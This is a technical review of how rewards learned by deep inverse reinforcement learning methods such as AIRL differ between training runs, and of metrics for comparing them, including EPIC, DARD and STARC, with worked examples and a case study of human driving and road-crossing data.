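# How much deep inverse reinforcement learning rewards vary across random seeds and hyperparameters

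## How do deep methods turn demonstrations into a reward, and where does chance enter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward, a number for each situation and action, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL is meant for tasks where nobody knows how to specify those numbers. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences in Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and built from 110 million trips. Cognitive scientists also use IRL to study human decisions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026),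 in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards from 52 participants crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway.

Deep IRL represents the reward with a neural network. The network starts from random weights, and its training depends on many random draws and settings, so two training runs on the same demonstrations can produce different rewards. Someone who only wants a robot to copy the expert may never notice the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer the expert's aims from the learned reward or use it to train a new robot.

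### The inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

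In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the reward is unknown, and the task is to find one that explains an expert's demonstrations, which record the states the expert visited and the actions it took in them. Benchmarks usually have a ground-truth reward to check against, because researchers train an artificial expert on a known reward and then hide that reward from the IRL algorithm.

Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward, because many rewards fit them equally well (the set of all such rewards is called the feasible set). A reward of zero everywhere fits because it makes every behaviour optimal, and many less trivial rewards fit too. Every IRL method therefore needs a further assumption about how the expert's choices depend on the reward.

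### The maximum-entropy expert

Most deep methods assume an expert who maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness, or entropy. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this model in 2008. In an environment without random transitions, and leaving discounting aside, it gives each trajectory τ a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

p(τ) ∝ exp(Σ r(s, a))

A trajectory worth one unit less is about 2.7 times less likely, but never impossible. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this one of the model's main strengths, because real demonstrators make mistakes and a model of perfect experts would treat their data as impossible. In state s, the expert picks action a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q is the long-run value of taking the action, V is the value of being in the state, and both include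 the entropy bonus. The difference Q − V is called the advantage.

Fitting the reward is then a maximum-likelihood problem. Each gradient step raises the reward on the expert's transitions and lowers it on the transitions that the best policy under the current reward would produce. Lowering it takes more computation, because finding that policy is a full reinforcement-learning problem. Dynamic programming solves this problem exactly in small, discrete environments. Elsewhere, deep methods train a policy alongside the reward and sample from that policy instead. It is always somewhat out of date, so the reward gradient is somewhat wrong, and the size of the error varies between training runs.

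### The adversarial loop

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that this scheme is mathematically the same as a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces samples and another classifies them as real or produced. Their argument was theoretical and dealt with whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a direct implementation learned poorly, so they classified single transitions instead. Much of the later work uses the resulting method, AIRL. Its generator is the policy in training, and its discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert. Training repeats four steps.

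1. The generator acts in the environment, and the program stores the resulting trajectories, or rollouts.
2. The discriminator takes one or more gradient steps on a classification task, with expert transitions as one class and generator transitions as the other.
3. The program computes a reward for each generator transition from the discriminator's output D, as log D − log(1 − D).
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the generator to collect more of that reward.

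What makes a reward recoverable is the form of the discriminator:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

The generator's action probability π(a|s) is known, so only f has to be learned. With this D, the reward in step 3 is f − log π(a|s). Averaged over the generator's behaviour, that is the learned score plus an entropy bonus, which is what an expert maximizes under the maximum-entropy model. If the loop reaches its ideal end, where generator and expert behave identically, then D is ½ everywhere, exp f equals the expert's action probability, and f is the expert's advantage.

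An advantage is not yet a reward. It mixes what an action pays now with what it leads to later. Fu and colleagues therefore split f in two:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The learned reward is the function g. The function h depends only on the state and absorbs the part of the advantage that comes from future value. In a toy problem with 16 states and 4 actions, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, but got a distorted version of the advantage when g could also depend on the action.

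It is doubtful how far that success carries over. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the split is unique only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the environment's states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches the exact equilibrium. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the MuJoCo simulated robots or Atari games satisfy the connectivity condition, and they note that the theory does not show AIRL converges. The state-only restriction can also make imitation worse. On the simulated Half-Cheetah robot, Fu and colleagues report an average score of 892 for state-only AIRL over five runs, against 1,840 without the restriction and 1,811 for the expert. Anyone who mainly wants good imitation will therefore drop the restriction and lose the guarantee of a unique split.

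The older method GAIL uses nearly the same loop for a different purpose. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe their aim as "directly extracting a policy from data", and treat the reward as a detour. They look for a saddle point of

E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where the discriminator maximizes, the policy minimizes, H is the policy's entropy and λ its weight. (High D means "generator" here, the reverse of AIRL.) GAIL's discriminator is an unrestricted network with no slot for π. When training succeeds it outputs ½ everywhere and contains no information about what the expert wanted. AIRL's discriminator also ends at ½, but the known π inside the formula forces f to carry the expert's preferences. A reward taken from a GAIL discriminator partway through training mostly describes how that particular generator still differed from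 the expert, so there is little reason to expect two runs to agree on it.

### Rewards that count as the same

Some differences between learned rewards are harmless. The standard case is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory these terms cancel in sequence until only −Φ(s₀) remains, the potential of the starting state. As *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out, the policy has no influence on where an episode starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. (In episodes of finite length, Φ has to be zero at the end.) Multiplying a reward by a positive constant λ also preserves the ranking. Together these changes define the reward equivalence class. Two rewards R_A and R_B belong to the same class if

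R_B = λR_A + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

Two members can look very different, even in a simple maze. One might give a reward only at the exit, while another gives the same reward at the exit plus a reward for every step towards it and a penalty for every step away. If Φ is minus the distance from the exit, the second is roughly a shaped copy of the first. Comparing their values directly would show a large but meaningless difference. This is the reason for measures such as EPIC, a distance that *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) constructs to ignore shaping and scale.

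Rewards that differ only in scale or shaping are not fully equivalent. Gleave and Toyer observe that rescaling a reward changes the behaviour of a maximum-entropy expert, because a larger scale factor λ makes the expert less random. Under that model, the demonstrations contain information about scale, and dividing out the scale discards it. Shaping is harmless in a new environment only if it is computed from the state that follows. AIRL's g(s,a) does not take the next state as input, so any shaping it has absorbed depends on the old transitions. Fu and colleagues show that such a reward can lead to the wrong policy once the transitions change.

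### Where two runs part ways

A run is one complete training of a reward model with one random seed and one set of hyperparameters. The run-to-run spread is how far apart the rewards from several runs on the same demonstrations lie. Runs can diverge at any of these points:

- The initial weights of g, h and the policy. Ho and Ermon drew new ones for every network at the start of each trial.
- The order of minibatches, meaning which expert and generator transitions go into each discriminator step.
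- The environment rollouts, which depend on random starting states, random transitions and actions sampled from the policy.
- The policy optimizer, which works from noisy estimates and can settle on different policies for the same reward.
- The stopping time. The reward keeps moving as long as the loop runs, and researchers often stop at a fixed budget of steps.
- The hyperparameters, such as learning rates, network sizes and the number of discriminator steps per round.
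- The sample of demonstrations, if the experimenter draws a new one for each run.

These sources of randomness interact, because the discriminator trains on the generator's rollouts and its output is the generator's reward. A small early difference in where the generator goes changes the transitions the discriminator trains on, which changes the next reward and, in turn, where the generator goes next. No data corrects the reward in places that neither the expert nor the generator visits, so its values there come from the initial weights and the network's extrapolation.

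Some direct evidence on the policy optimizer comes from outside IRL. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning with two fixed reward objectives and three seeds for each. With the objective that rewarded accuracy, the measured effect on behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the objectives. Three seeds is a small sample, but the reward was fixed in that experiment. In adversarial IRL the reward also changes during training, which seems more likely to increase the variation than to reduce it.

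The balance between the two networks is another weak point. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one discriminator step per policy step leaves the discriminator under-trained and the reward noisy. Its remedies are several discriminator steps per round, a replay buffer that mixes in older samples, and a cap on extreme rewards, each of which adds a hyperparameter. In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, from the documentation of the open-source Python library imitation, the example script takes 16 discriminator steps per round, while the library's default is 2. The script trains for 20,000 environment steps, but a comment in the code recommends 2,000,000 to match the expert. Users who run the script unchanged will probably get quite different rewards from those who follow the comment.

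"The seed" can be ambiguous. The same script passes one number to the environment, the routine that samples 60 or more expert episodes, and the policy optimizer. Changing that number changes both the demonstrations and the training randomness, so a comparison across seeds would mix their effects. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot-arm imitation, uses a cleaner definition in which the demonstrations and recipe stay the same and only the training randomness changes.

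Even with the same seed, two runs can differ. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and floating-point sums depend slightly on the order. Different hardware or library versions have similar effects. These differences start out tiny, but the feedback loop can amplify them.

### Same behaviour, different reward

Variation in the policy's behaviour is separate from variation in the reward, and papers mostly report the former. Fu and colleagues' benchmark tables, for instance, give the generator's average score over five runs, which doesn't show whether the five rewards were similar. Behaviour scores can also vary without any difference in seed. In the robot-arm study, the same trained policy scored differently when tested twice, whereas a frozen reward network always returns the same number for the same transition.

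Different runs can produce the same behaviour but learn different rewards. Kang gives a construction for AIRL with deterministic transitions and a g that may depend on the action. For any function h of the state, set g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s), where π_E is the expert's policy. The h terms cancel inside f, leaving log π_E(a|s) for every choice of h. Two runs could therefore end with the same policy and the same discriminator output everywhere, but return different functions g as the reward. A single fixed reward can also yield different policies, as in *Why2Speak*.

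The different versions of g in Kang's construction differ only by shaping, so they rank all policies identically as long as the transitions stay the same. Gleave and Toyer describe a more harmful disagreement, in which two rewards can both fit the demonstrations but favour different actions in states the expert never visited.

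## How can two learned rewards be compared?

The L₂ distance between two learned rewards, which averages their squared differences over many transitions, is an unreliable measure of whether they order policies the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rescaling a reward can make the distance arbitrarily large, even though multiplying by a positive constant leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that when ε is very small, the rewards εR and −εR are almost identical numerically but order policies in opposite ways.

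Researchers have more often trained a new policy on each reward and compared what the policies achieve. This takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from either the reward or the policy optimizer. The optimizer's results also vary between seeds, which would make differences between the rewards harder to measure. Two rewards can also lead to the same behaviour even though they disagree. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so the error shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent picks C over B.

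### EPIC: removing the shaping

EPIC compares the two rewards directly, without training a policy. Its first step, canonicalization, rewrites each reward in a standard form that no longer depends on shaping:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γE[R(s′,A,S′)] − E[R(s,A,S′)] − γE[R(S,A,S′)]

S and S′ are independent random draws from one fixed distribution over states, and A is a random draw from a fixed distribution over actions. So the second term is the average reward for leaving s′, discounted once, and the third is the average reward for leaving s.

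This works because the formula cancels any shaping γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added to R. The shaping changes the average reward for leaving s by γE[Φ] − Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the −Φ(s). It changes the average reward for leaving s′ by γE[Φ] − Φ(s′), so adding γ times that average cancels the γΦ(s′). Only constants remain, and the last term of the formula cancels them if S and S′ have the same distribution.

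### EPIC: from correlation to distance

The second step deals with scale. EPIC evaluates both canonical rewards on transitions from a coverage distribution, computes their Pearson correlation ρ, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change its correlation with another reward, so D does not change either. D ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposition. Uncorrelated rewards have a D of 0.71, rather than 0.5 or 1, which makes published distances easy to misread.

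| Correlation ρ | Angle between the rewards | Distance D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.71 |
| −0.2 | 102° | 0.77 |

The middle column treats the correlation ρ as the cosine of an angle θ. If each reward is a list of numbers centred on its mean, θ is the angle between the two lists, and D equals sin(θ/2). D rises quickly as the correlation falls below 1, and is already 0.22 at a correlation of 0.9.

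A world with two states, 0 and 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Let γ be 0.5, let all distributions be uniform, and let the reward depend only on the two states of a transition. R_A gives 1 for arriving in state 1. R_B looks quite different, giving 4 for moving from 0 to 1 and −4 for moving back. R_C gives 1 for any change of state.

| Transition | R_A | R_B | R_C | C(R_A) | C(R_B) | C(R_C) |
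|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The raw correlation between R_A and R_B is 0.71, which gives a distance of 0.38. Canonicalizing R_B uses the average reward for leaving each state, which is 2 for state 0 and −2 for state 1, and the overall average, which is 0. The entry for 0 → 1 becomes 4 + 0.5·(−2) − 2 − 0 = 1, and the other entries are computed the same way. C(R_B) is exactly twice C(R_A), so their correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. R_B is 2R_A plus shaping with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 4.

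R_C differs from R_A in the behavior it rewards. An agent that can choose where to go would settle in state 1 under R_A but keep switching states under R_C. The canonical forms of the two rewards have zero correlation, so the distance between them is 0.71.

### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem of *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* concerns regret, here the return that an agent loses, as measured by R_A, if it follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A. The loss is at most

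16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

The possible loss is proportional to the EPIC distance. It also grows with the size of the rewards, how far ahead the agent looks, and a number K that measures coverage. K must be large enough that the coverage distribution gives every transition at least 1/K of the probability that either optimal policy gives it at any time step. If an optimal policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no bound. A uniform distribution always has a finite K, but it can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 cells with four moves.

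The bound is loose even with ideal coverage. If every reward is +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so even with K at its minimum of 1, the theorem adds nothing unless D is below 1/8, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97. A distance of 0.3 therefore gives no useful estimate of lost return. The theorem seems best read as a statement about the limit, that regret goes to zero as the distance does, including in environments with different transitions.

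The measured distance also depends on the coverage distribution. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* includes a hand-made reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward of a simulated maze except for a higher reward near a spot that agents rarely reach. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions, practically zero on transitions from an expert, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage did badly, and only the mixture gave a distance large enough to predict this. This rules out using the demonstrations alone as the coverage distribution when comparing seeds, because runs are most likely to agree on those transitions and the result would be little evidence of how they compare on others.

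### Distance to the truth and distance between runs

Benchmark studies usually compare each learned reward with the ground truth. That does not determine how far the runs lie from each other. Suppose that two runs each correlate 0.9 with the truth, an angle of 26 degrees. If both err in the same direction, they may coincide, with a correlation of 1. If they err in opposite directions, the angle between them is 52 degrees and their correlation is 0.62. In general, two runs whose correlations with the truth are ρ₁ and ρ₂ correlate with each other somewhere in the range

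ρ₁ρ₂ ± √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

provided that all three comparisons use the same canonicalization and the same coverage distribution. For two runs at 0.9, the corresponding distances run from 0 to 0.44. If their errors are uncorrelated, the two runs correlate at 0.81, a distance of 0.31, which is more than the 0.22 that separates each of them from the truth.

The range of possible correlations between two runs widens quickly as their correlation with the true reward falls. Two runs that each correlate 0.5 with the true reward may correlate with each other anywhere from −0.5 to 1. So if five seeds all give rewards at the same distance from the true one, the runs may have produced the same wrong reward five times or five quite different ones.

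The reverse inference, from the distance between runs to their error, is more useful because outside benchmarks there is no ground truth to compare with. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two runs is at most the sum of their distances to the truth. If two runs are 0.4 apart, at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the truth. Two runs that agree, however, can both be far from the truth. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests grouping learned rewards into clusters and giving more credence to larger clusters, since several methods then arrived at a similar answer. That argument is much weaker for seeds of a single method, because they share demonstrations, architecture and assumptions about the expert, and can share the resulting errors.

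### Episode returns and nearest points

The same paper tested EPIC against two simpler distances. Episode return correlation (ERC) adds up each reward over whole episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. It is easy to compute but ignores where in an episode the reward falls. Shaping also leaves ERC unchanged only if episodes start from a fixed state and, when they have finite length, end in a fixed state. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, so if the starting state s₀ varies between episodes, a suitable Φ can push the distance between any two rewards towards 0 or 1. In PointMass, where an agent on a line tries to reach the origin, the ERC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56. EPIC distances between equivalent rewards in that task were less than 0.001.

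In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the EPIC distance between a running reward and a backflip reward was about 0.71 for every pairing, but the ERC distance was lower when both rewards favoured the same direction.

Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) searches all rewards equivalent to R_A for the one closest to R_B, then divides that distance by the corresponding distance for a reward of zero. Like EPIC, it is meant to ignore only shaping and scale. But it is not symmetric, so the distance from run 1 to run 2 can differ from the distance from run 2 to run 1. Outside small discrete environments, the search also requires gradient descent on a neural network for Φ, which adds optimization noise. NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent PointMass rewards, and in two robot tasks its distances often exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1. For 25 comparisons, it took over eight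 hours and still had confidence intervals up to 0.32 wide, whereas a reduced version of EPIC took 17 seconds and had intervals no wider than about 0.02.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include transitions that cannot happen, such as a robot arm jumping from one pose to another. This is intentional, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment, and two rewards that differ there could lead to different behaviour. The EPIC paper compares two such rewards, Path and Cliff, in a small grid world. They have the same best route when every move succeeds, but different ones when the agent may slip into a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, although policies trained without slipping would look the same.

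For a learned network, the reward of an impossible transition is extrapolation. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that this can spoil the comparison. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps both of EPIC's steps but draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

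Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping cancels as before. The last term can still pair an S′ with an S″ that never follows it, but the two states are at least close together.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on rewards learned by two methods other than IRL, with five seeds for each. One method fitted a network directly to reward values (regression), and the other learned from preferences between trajectories. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, policies trained on the regression reward had an average return of 82.3, about the same as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on the preference reward averaged only 32.8. Yet the preference reward was closer to the true reward by EPIC distance, at 0.165 against 0.182 for regression on random-action coverage. DARD ranked the two correctly, with 0.050 for regression and 0.064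 for the preference reward, but this small gap gave little indication of how much their returns differed.

Their second task, in which an agent steers around bouncing balls, supports the proposed explanation. The EPIC distance between the regression reward and the true reward was 0.69, close to the value for an unrelated reward, although policies trained on the regression reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true one. When the researchers also trained the network on the scrambled transitions that EPIC uses, the distance fell to 0.014. They had chosen the network's inputs to be vulnerable to this problem, so 0.69 is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

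Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly in environments where nearby transitions have nearly the same reward, as happens with short time steps and a smooth reward. DARD then subtracts almost equal numbers, and the difference is mostly noise from the network. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD has no proven regret bound. They also construct an environment with three states in a fixed cycle, where DARD treats two rewards as different even though they agree on every possible transition, because they differ on impossible ones.

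How much this affects comparisons between seeds depends on the reward network's inputs. If the network takes s, a and s′, EPIC averages the network's arbitrary outputs for impossible transitions into the canonical reward, which should make runs look further apart than they are within the environment. AIRL's standard g(s,a) doesn't take s′ as input, so an impossible next state can't change its output, although it still extrapolates to unvisited states and actions.

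### Next-state redistribution and STARC

Skalse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that EPIC removes differences due to shaping and scale but not those due to next-state redistribution. In a given environment, redistribution moves reward from one possible next state to another without changing an action's average reward over the states it may lead to, so every policy's expected return stays the same. Whenever two rewards order policies identically in that environment, they differ only by redistribution, shaping and positive scaling.

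R_A and R_C from the two-state example show the effect. Suppose that every action in state 1 leads to either state with probability ½. The average reward for acting in state 1 is then ½ under both rewards, and the two rewards are identical for transitions from state 0. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both, but their EPIC distance is 0.71. In a deterministic environment, redistribution changes the reward only on impossible transitions, so this objection is related to the one behind DARD.

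Redistribution can also make an EPIC distance too small. For example, suppose two tiny rewards are exact negatives of each other, and both are given the same large extra component that averages to zero over next states. This component dominates the correlation and brings the EPIC distance close to 0. It adds nothing to any policy's return, so the best policy under one reward is still the worst under the other. The regret bound in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* still holds because it measures the loss relative to the size of the reward. Skalse and colleagues measure it relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, which seems more relevant for one fixed environment.

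Their own family of metrics, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), first maps each reward to a form free of both shaping and redistribution, then divides by a measure of its size, and finally takes a distance. One such form is

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where S′ follows the environment's transitions and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, for example one that acts at random. This is simply the advantage of action a under that policy. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies the same way. For finite environments, Skalse and colleagues proved that it bounds the worst-case regret from above and from below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small loss.

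In practice, STARC's improvement over EPIC is moderate. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric built in the same way. Larger environments require estimating V, usually with another neural network. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this iterative estimation can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

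Sampling noise is perhaps the greater obstacle. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. The distance should be 0, but their estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. Without noise, a distance of 0.9 would mean that the two rewards correlate at only 0.6. Their estimate of the distance between the true reward and a random one was 1.38. The estimates still put the rewards in the correct order, which was enough for their purpose, but a study of seeds also needs the size of the distance.

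### Choosing a metric for seeds

Comparing ten seeds pairwise involves 45 pairs, so the metric should be quick to compute, symmetric and on the same scale for every pair. NPEC does not meet these requirements, and ERC is too unreliable when starting states vary. The remaining options are EPIC, DARD and STARC, and the best choice depends on the reward's form and intended use.

For a state-only reward g(s), EPIC is adequate. The reward's canonical form reduces to γ(g(s′) − E[g]), so there is no shaping to remove and the distance depends only on how well the two runs' rewards correlate over the states where transitions end.

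A reward g(s,a) is harder to compare. Any shaping it has absorbed takes the form γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), where S′ is the next state under the training environment's transitions. This term depends only on the state and action, and in general neither EPIC nor DARD cancels it completely. Two AIRL runs that differ only in Kang's arbitrary function h would usually have a positive EPIC distance but a STARC distance of zero. STARC is the better measure if the reward will stay in the environment where it was learned, because the difference is harmless there. If the transitions may change, Fu and colleagues' result on absorbed shaping implies that the difference can matter, so the distance should include it, as EPIC's does.

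DARD is mainly suited to comparing reward networks that take the next state as input, provided that a good transition model exists and rewards vary noticeably between neighbouring transitions.

Nyanhongo and colleagues ran a test close to a seed comparison. They created agents with different behaviour, learned several rewards from separate sets of each agent's trajectories, and measured how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier matched each reward to its agent. With AIRL rewards in seven domains, the classifier was 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points more accurate using EPIC than using a raw Pearson distance without canonicalization. DARD beat EPIC in four domains. Their own metric, SRRD, which adapts the averages to the transitions actually sampled, beat the raw distance by 1.9 to 15.1 points. Canonicalization therefore helps with AIRL rewards, but often only slightly, perhaps because AIRL's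 h has already absorbed some of the shaping. But each reward was learned from different trajectories, so the test mixes the effect of the data with that of training randomness.

They also showed that EPIC's averages become unreliable when some rewards are missing. In an environment with eight states, they canonicalized randomly shaped versions of the same reward, which should all give the same value. The standard deviation of these values was 0 with every transition present, 2.84 with a third missing, and 7.36 with about three quarters missing. A neural reward can fill such gaps because it returns a number for any input, but some of those numbers will be extrapolated.

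In most continuous environments, EPIC is probably the best default for comparing seeds, though STARC is better where the environment is small enough to compute it exactly. All runs should use the same coverage distribution, which should mix expert and random behaviour, and the same batch of sampled transitions, so that sampling differences are not mistaken for reward differences. It also helps to measure the noise floor by comparing a learned reward with a shaped copy of itself, with the shaping potential evaluated at the actual next state. The true distance between the two is zero, so any distance the estimator returns is error, and distances between runs must exceed it to indicate a real difference.

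## How much do rewards from the same demonstrations differ between training runs?

Very few studies have compared the rewards from separate runs. The main one is by Kim and colleagues, who studied people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway. When only the training randomness changed, the rewards they inferred for the same person correlated at about 0.80 to 0.88 on average, a Pearson distance of roughly 0.25 to 0.32.

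### Several rewards for each person

Kim and colleagues trained a separate reward on each participant's episodes. On the crossing task, 52 people contributed a median of about 112 episodes each. Each state consists of 113 numbers, and the five actions are moving in one of four directions or doing nothing. On the highway task, 47 people contributed 44 to 168 episodes each, with 11 numbers per state and five actions. The researchers set aside some maps and traffic scenarios for testing and used the same remaining episodes in every run for a participant.

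The researchers compared three versions of AIRL. Standard AIRL has a reward network g(s,a) and a separate shaping term. The second version drops the shaping term. The third, their own SC-AIRL (State-Conditional AIRL), also drops it and replaces the single generator with four policies. These policies share one reward but add it up over different numbers of future steps, because people plan only a limited distance ahead. A small network then mixes the four policies according to the state. The researchers fitted that network after freezing the reward, so it doesn't affect the reward comparison.

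Standard AIRL and SC-AIRL each had three runs per participant, except standard AIRL on the highway task, which had two. For each pair of runs, Kim and colleagues took states that the participant had visited, computed both runs' rewards for all five actions in each state, and calculated the Pearson correlation between them. On the crossing task, each correlation covered about 22,700 pairs of rewards for a typical participant. On the highway task, they sampled 2,000 states per participant.

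The table gives mean correlations over participants. Ranges cover the different pairs of runs, or the different seeds in the last row.

| What differs between the two runs | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, standard AIRL | 0.843 to 0.850 | 0.833 |
| Seed, SC-AIRL | 0.796 to 0.799 | 0.868 to 0.876 |
| Seed, AIRL without shaping | not reported | 0.854 |
| Shaping term kept or dropped | 0.807 | 0.885 |
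| Planning depths in SC-AIRL | 0.84 | not reported |
| Standard AIRL or SC-AIRL | 0.748 to 0.754 | 0.857 |

### Changing only the seed

If the rewards were normally distributed, two runs with a correlation of 0.85 would still rank two randomly chosen state-action pairs differently about 18% of the time. Neither method is consistently more stable. Rewards from different SC-AIRL runs correlate less than those from standard AIRL runs on the crossing task, but more on the highway task.

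The averages are probably reliable despite the small number of runs, because they cover about 50 people and hardly change between pairs of seeds. Correlations for individual participants vary much more. The lowest correlation between two standard AIRL runs for any participant was 0.735 on the crossing task and 0.415 on the highway. At 0.415, by the same calculation, the two rewards would disagree on 36 pairs out of 100. A single run could therefore badly misrepresent one person's aims, even if the average correlation looks acceptable.

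Broad preferences did stay the same across seeds. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing states into ten groups by road zone and distance to the nearest car. In all ten, the average reward was higher for moving forward than for standing still, for both methods and all three seeds.

### Changing the settings

Kim and colleagues describe the agreement between standard AIRL and SC-AIRL as comparable to the agreement between runs of one method. That is accurate for the highway, but it seems to overstate the agreement slightly for the crossing task. There, the correlation between the methods was below the average correlation between runs of standard AIRL for all 52 participants, and below the average between runs of SC-AIRL for 46.

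Still, random variation in either reward lowers the correlation between the methods. The usual correction divides that correlation by the geometric mean of the two methods' between-run correlations, which gives about 0.91 for the crossing task and 1.00 for the highway. If the variation is independent between runs, most of the apparent disagreement between the methods comes from random variation in individual runs and would shrink if each reward were averaged over many seeds.

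The evidence is mixed on whether the shaping term affects the learned reward. On the highway task, rewards learned with and without the term had a correlation of 0.885, higher than that between two standard AIRL runs with different seeds. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the shaping term drops out of the reward, as the theory predicts. On the crossing task, the correlation with and without the term was 0.807, lower than that between any two standard AIRL runs with different seeds.

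Replacing SC-AIRL's planning depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 produced rewards that correlated with the originals at a median of 0.85 and a mean of 0.84. In comparable runs with the original depths, rewards from two seeds correlated at 0.798, so the choice of depths mattered less than the seed.

These comparisons may understate the effect of settings because almost all of them use the same seed on both sides. Two versions with the same seed may start from the same reward weights, which would make their final rewards more alike. The highway results support this, though with only one pair of figures. SC-AIRL and AIRL without shaping correlated at 0.876 when both used seed 7, but at 0.834 in the first set of runs, where the researchers had not fixed the seed. A fair test of a setting would also change the seed and compare the result with the spread from seeds alone.

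### Imitation scores agree more closely

Most imitation scores barely changed between the same runs. For standard AIRL, the share of held-out steps at which the policy's most likely action matched the participant's was 0.544 to 0.553 across seeds on the crossing task and 0.624 to 0.633 on the highway. SC-AIRL's scores were higher and equally stable. The gap between each agent's success rate and the participant's also stayed within 0.02 across seeds for both methods.

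The exception was the negative log-likelihood, which rises sharply when a policy gives a low probability to what the participant did. It ranged from 14.9 to 16.8 for standard AIRL on the crossing task.

This contrast is real, but the measures somewhat exaggerate it. An imitation score is an average over all participants, so gains for some offset losses for others, and two policies that make different mistakes equally often get the same score. The reward correlation compares the two reward functions entry by entry. A fairer comparison would measure how often the policies from two runs choose the same action in the same state.

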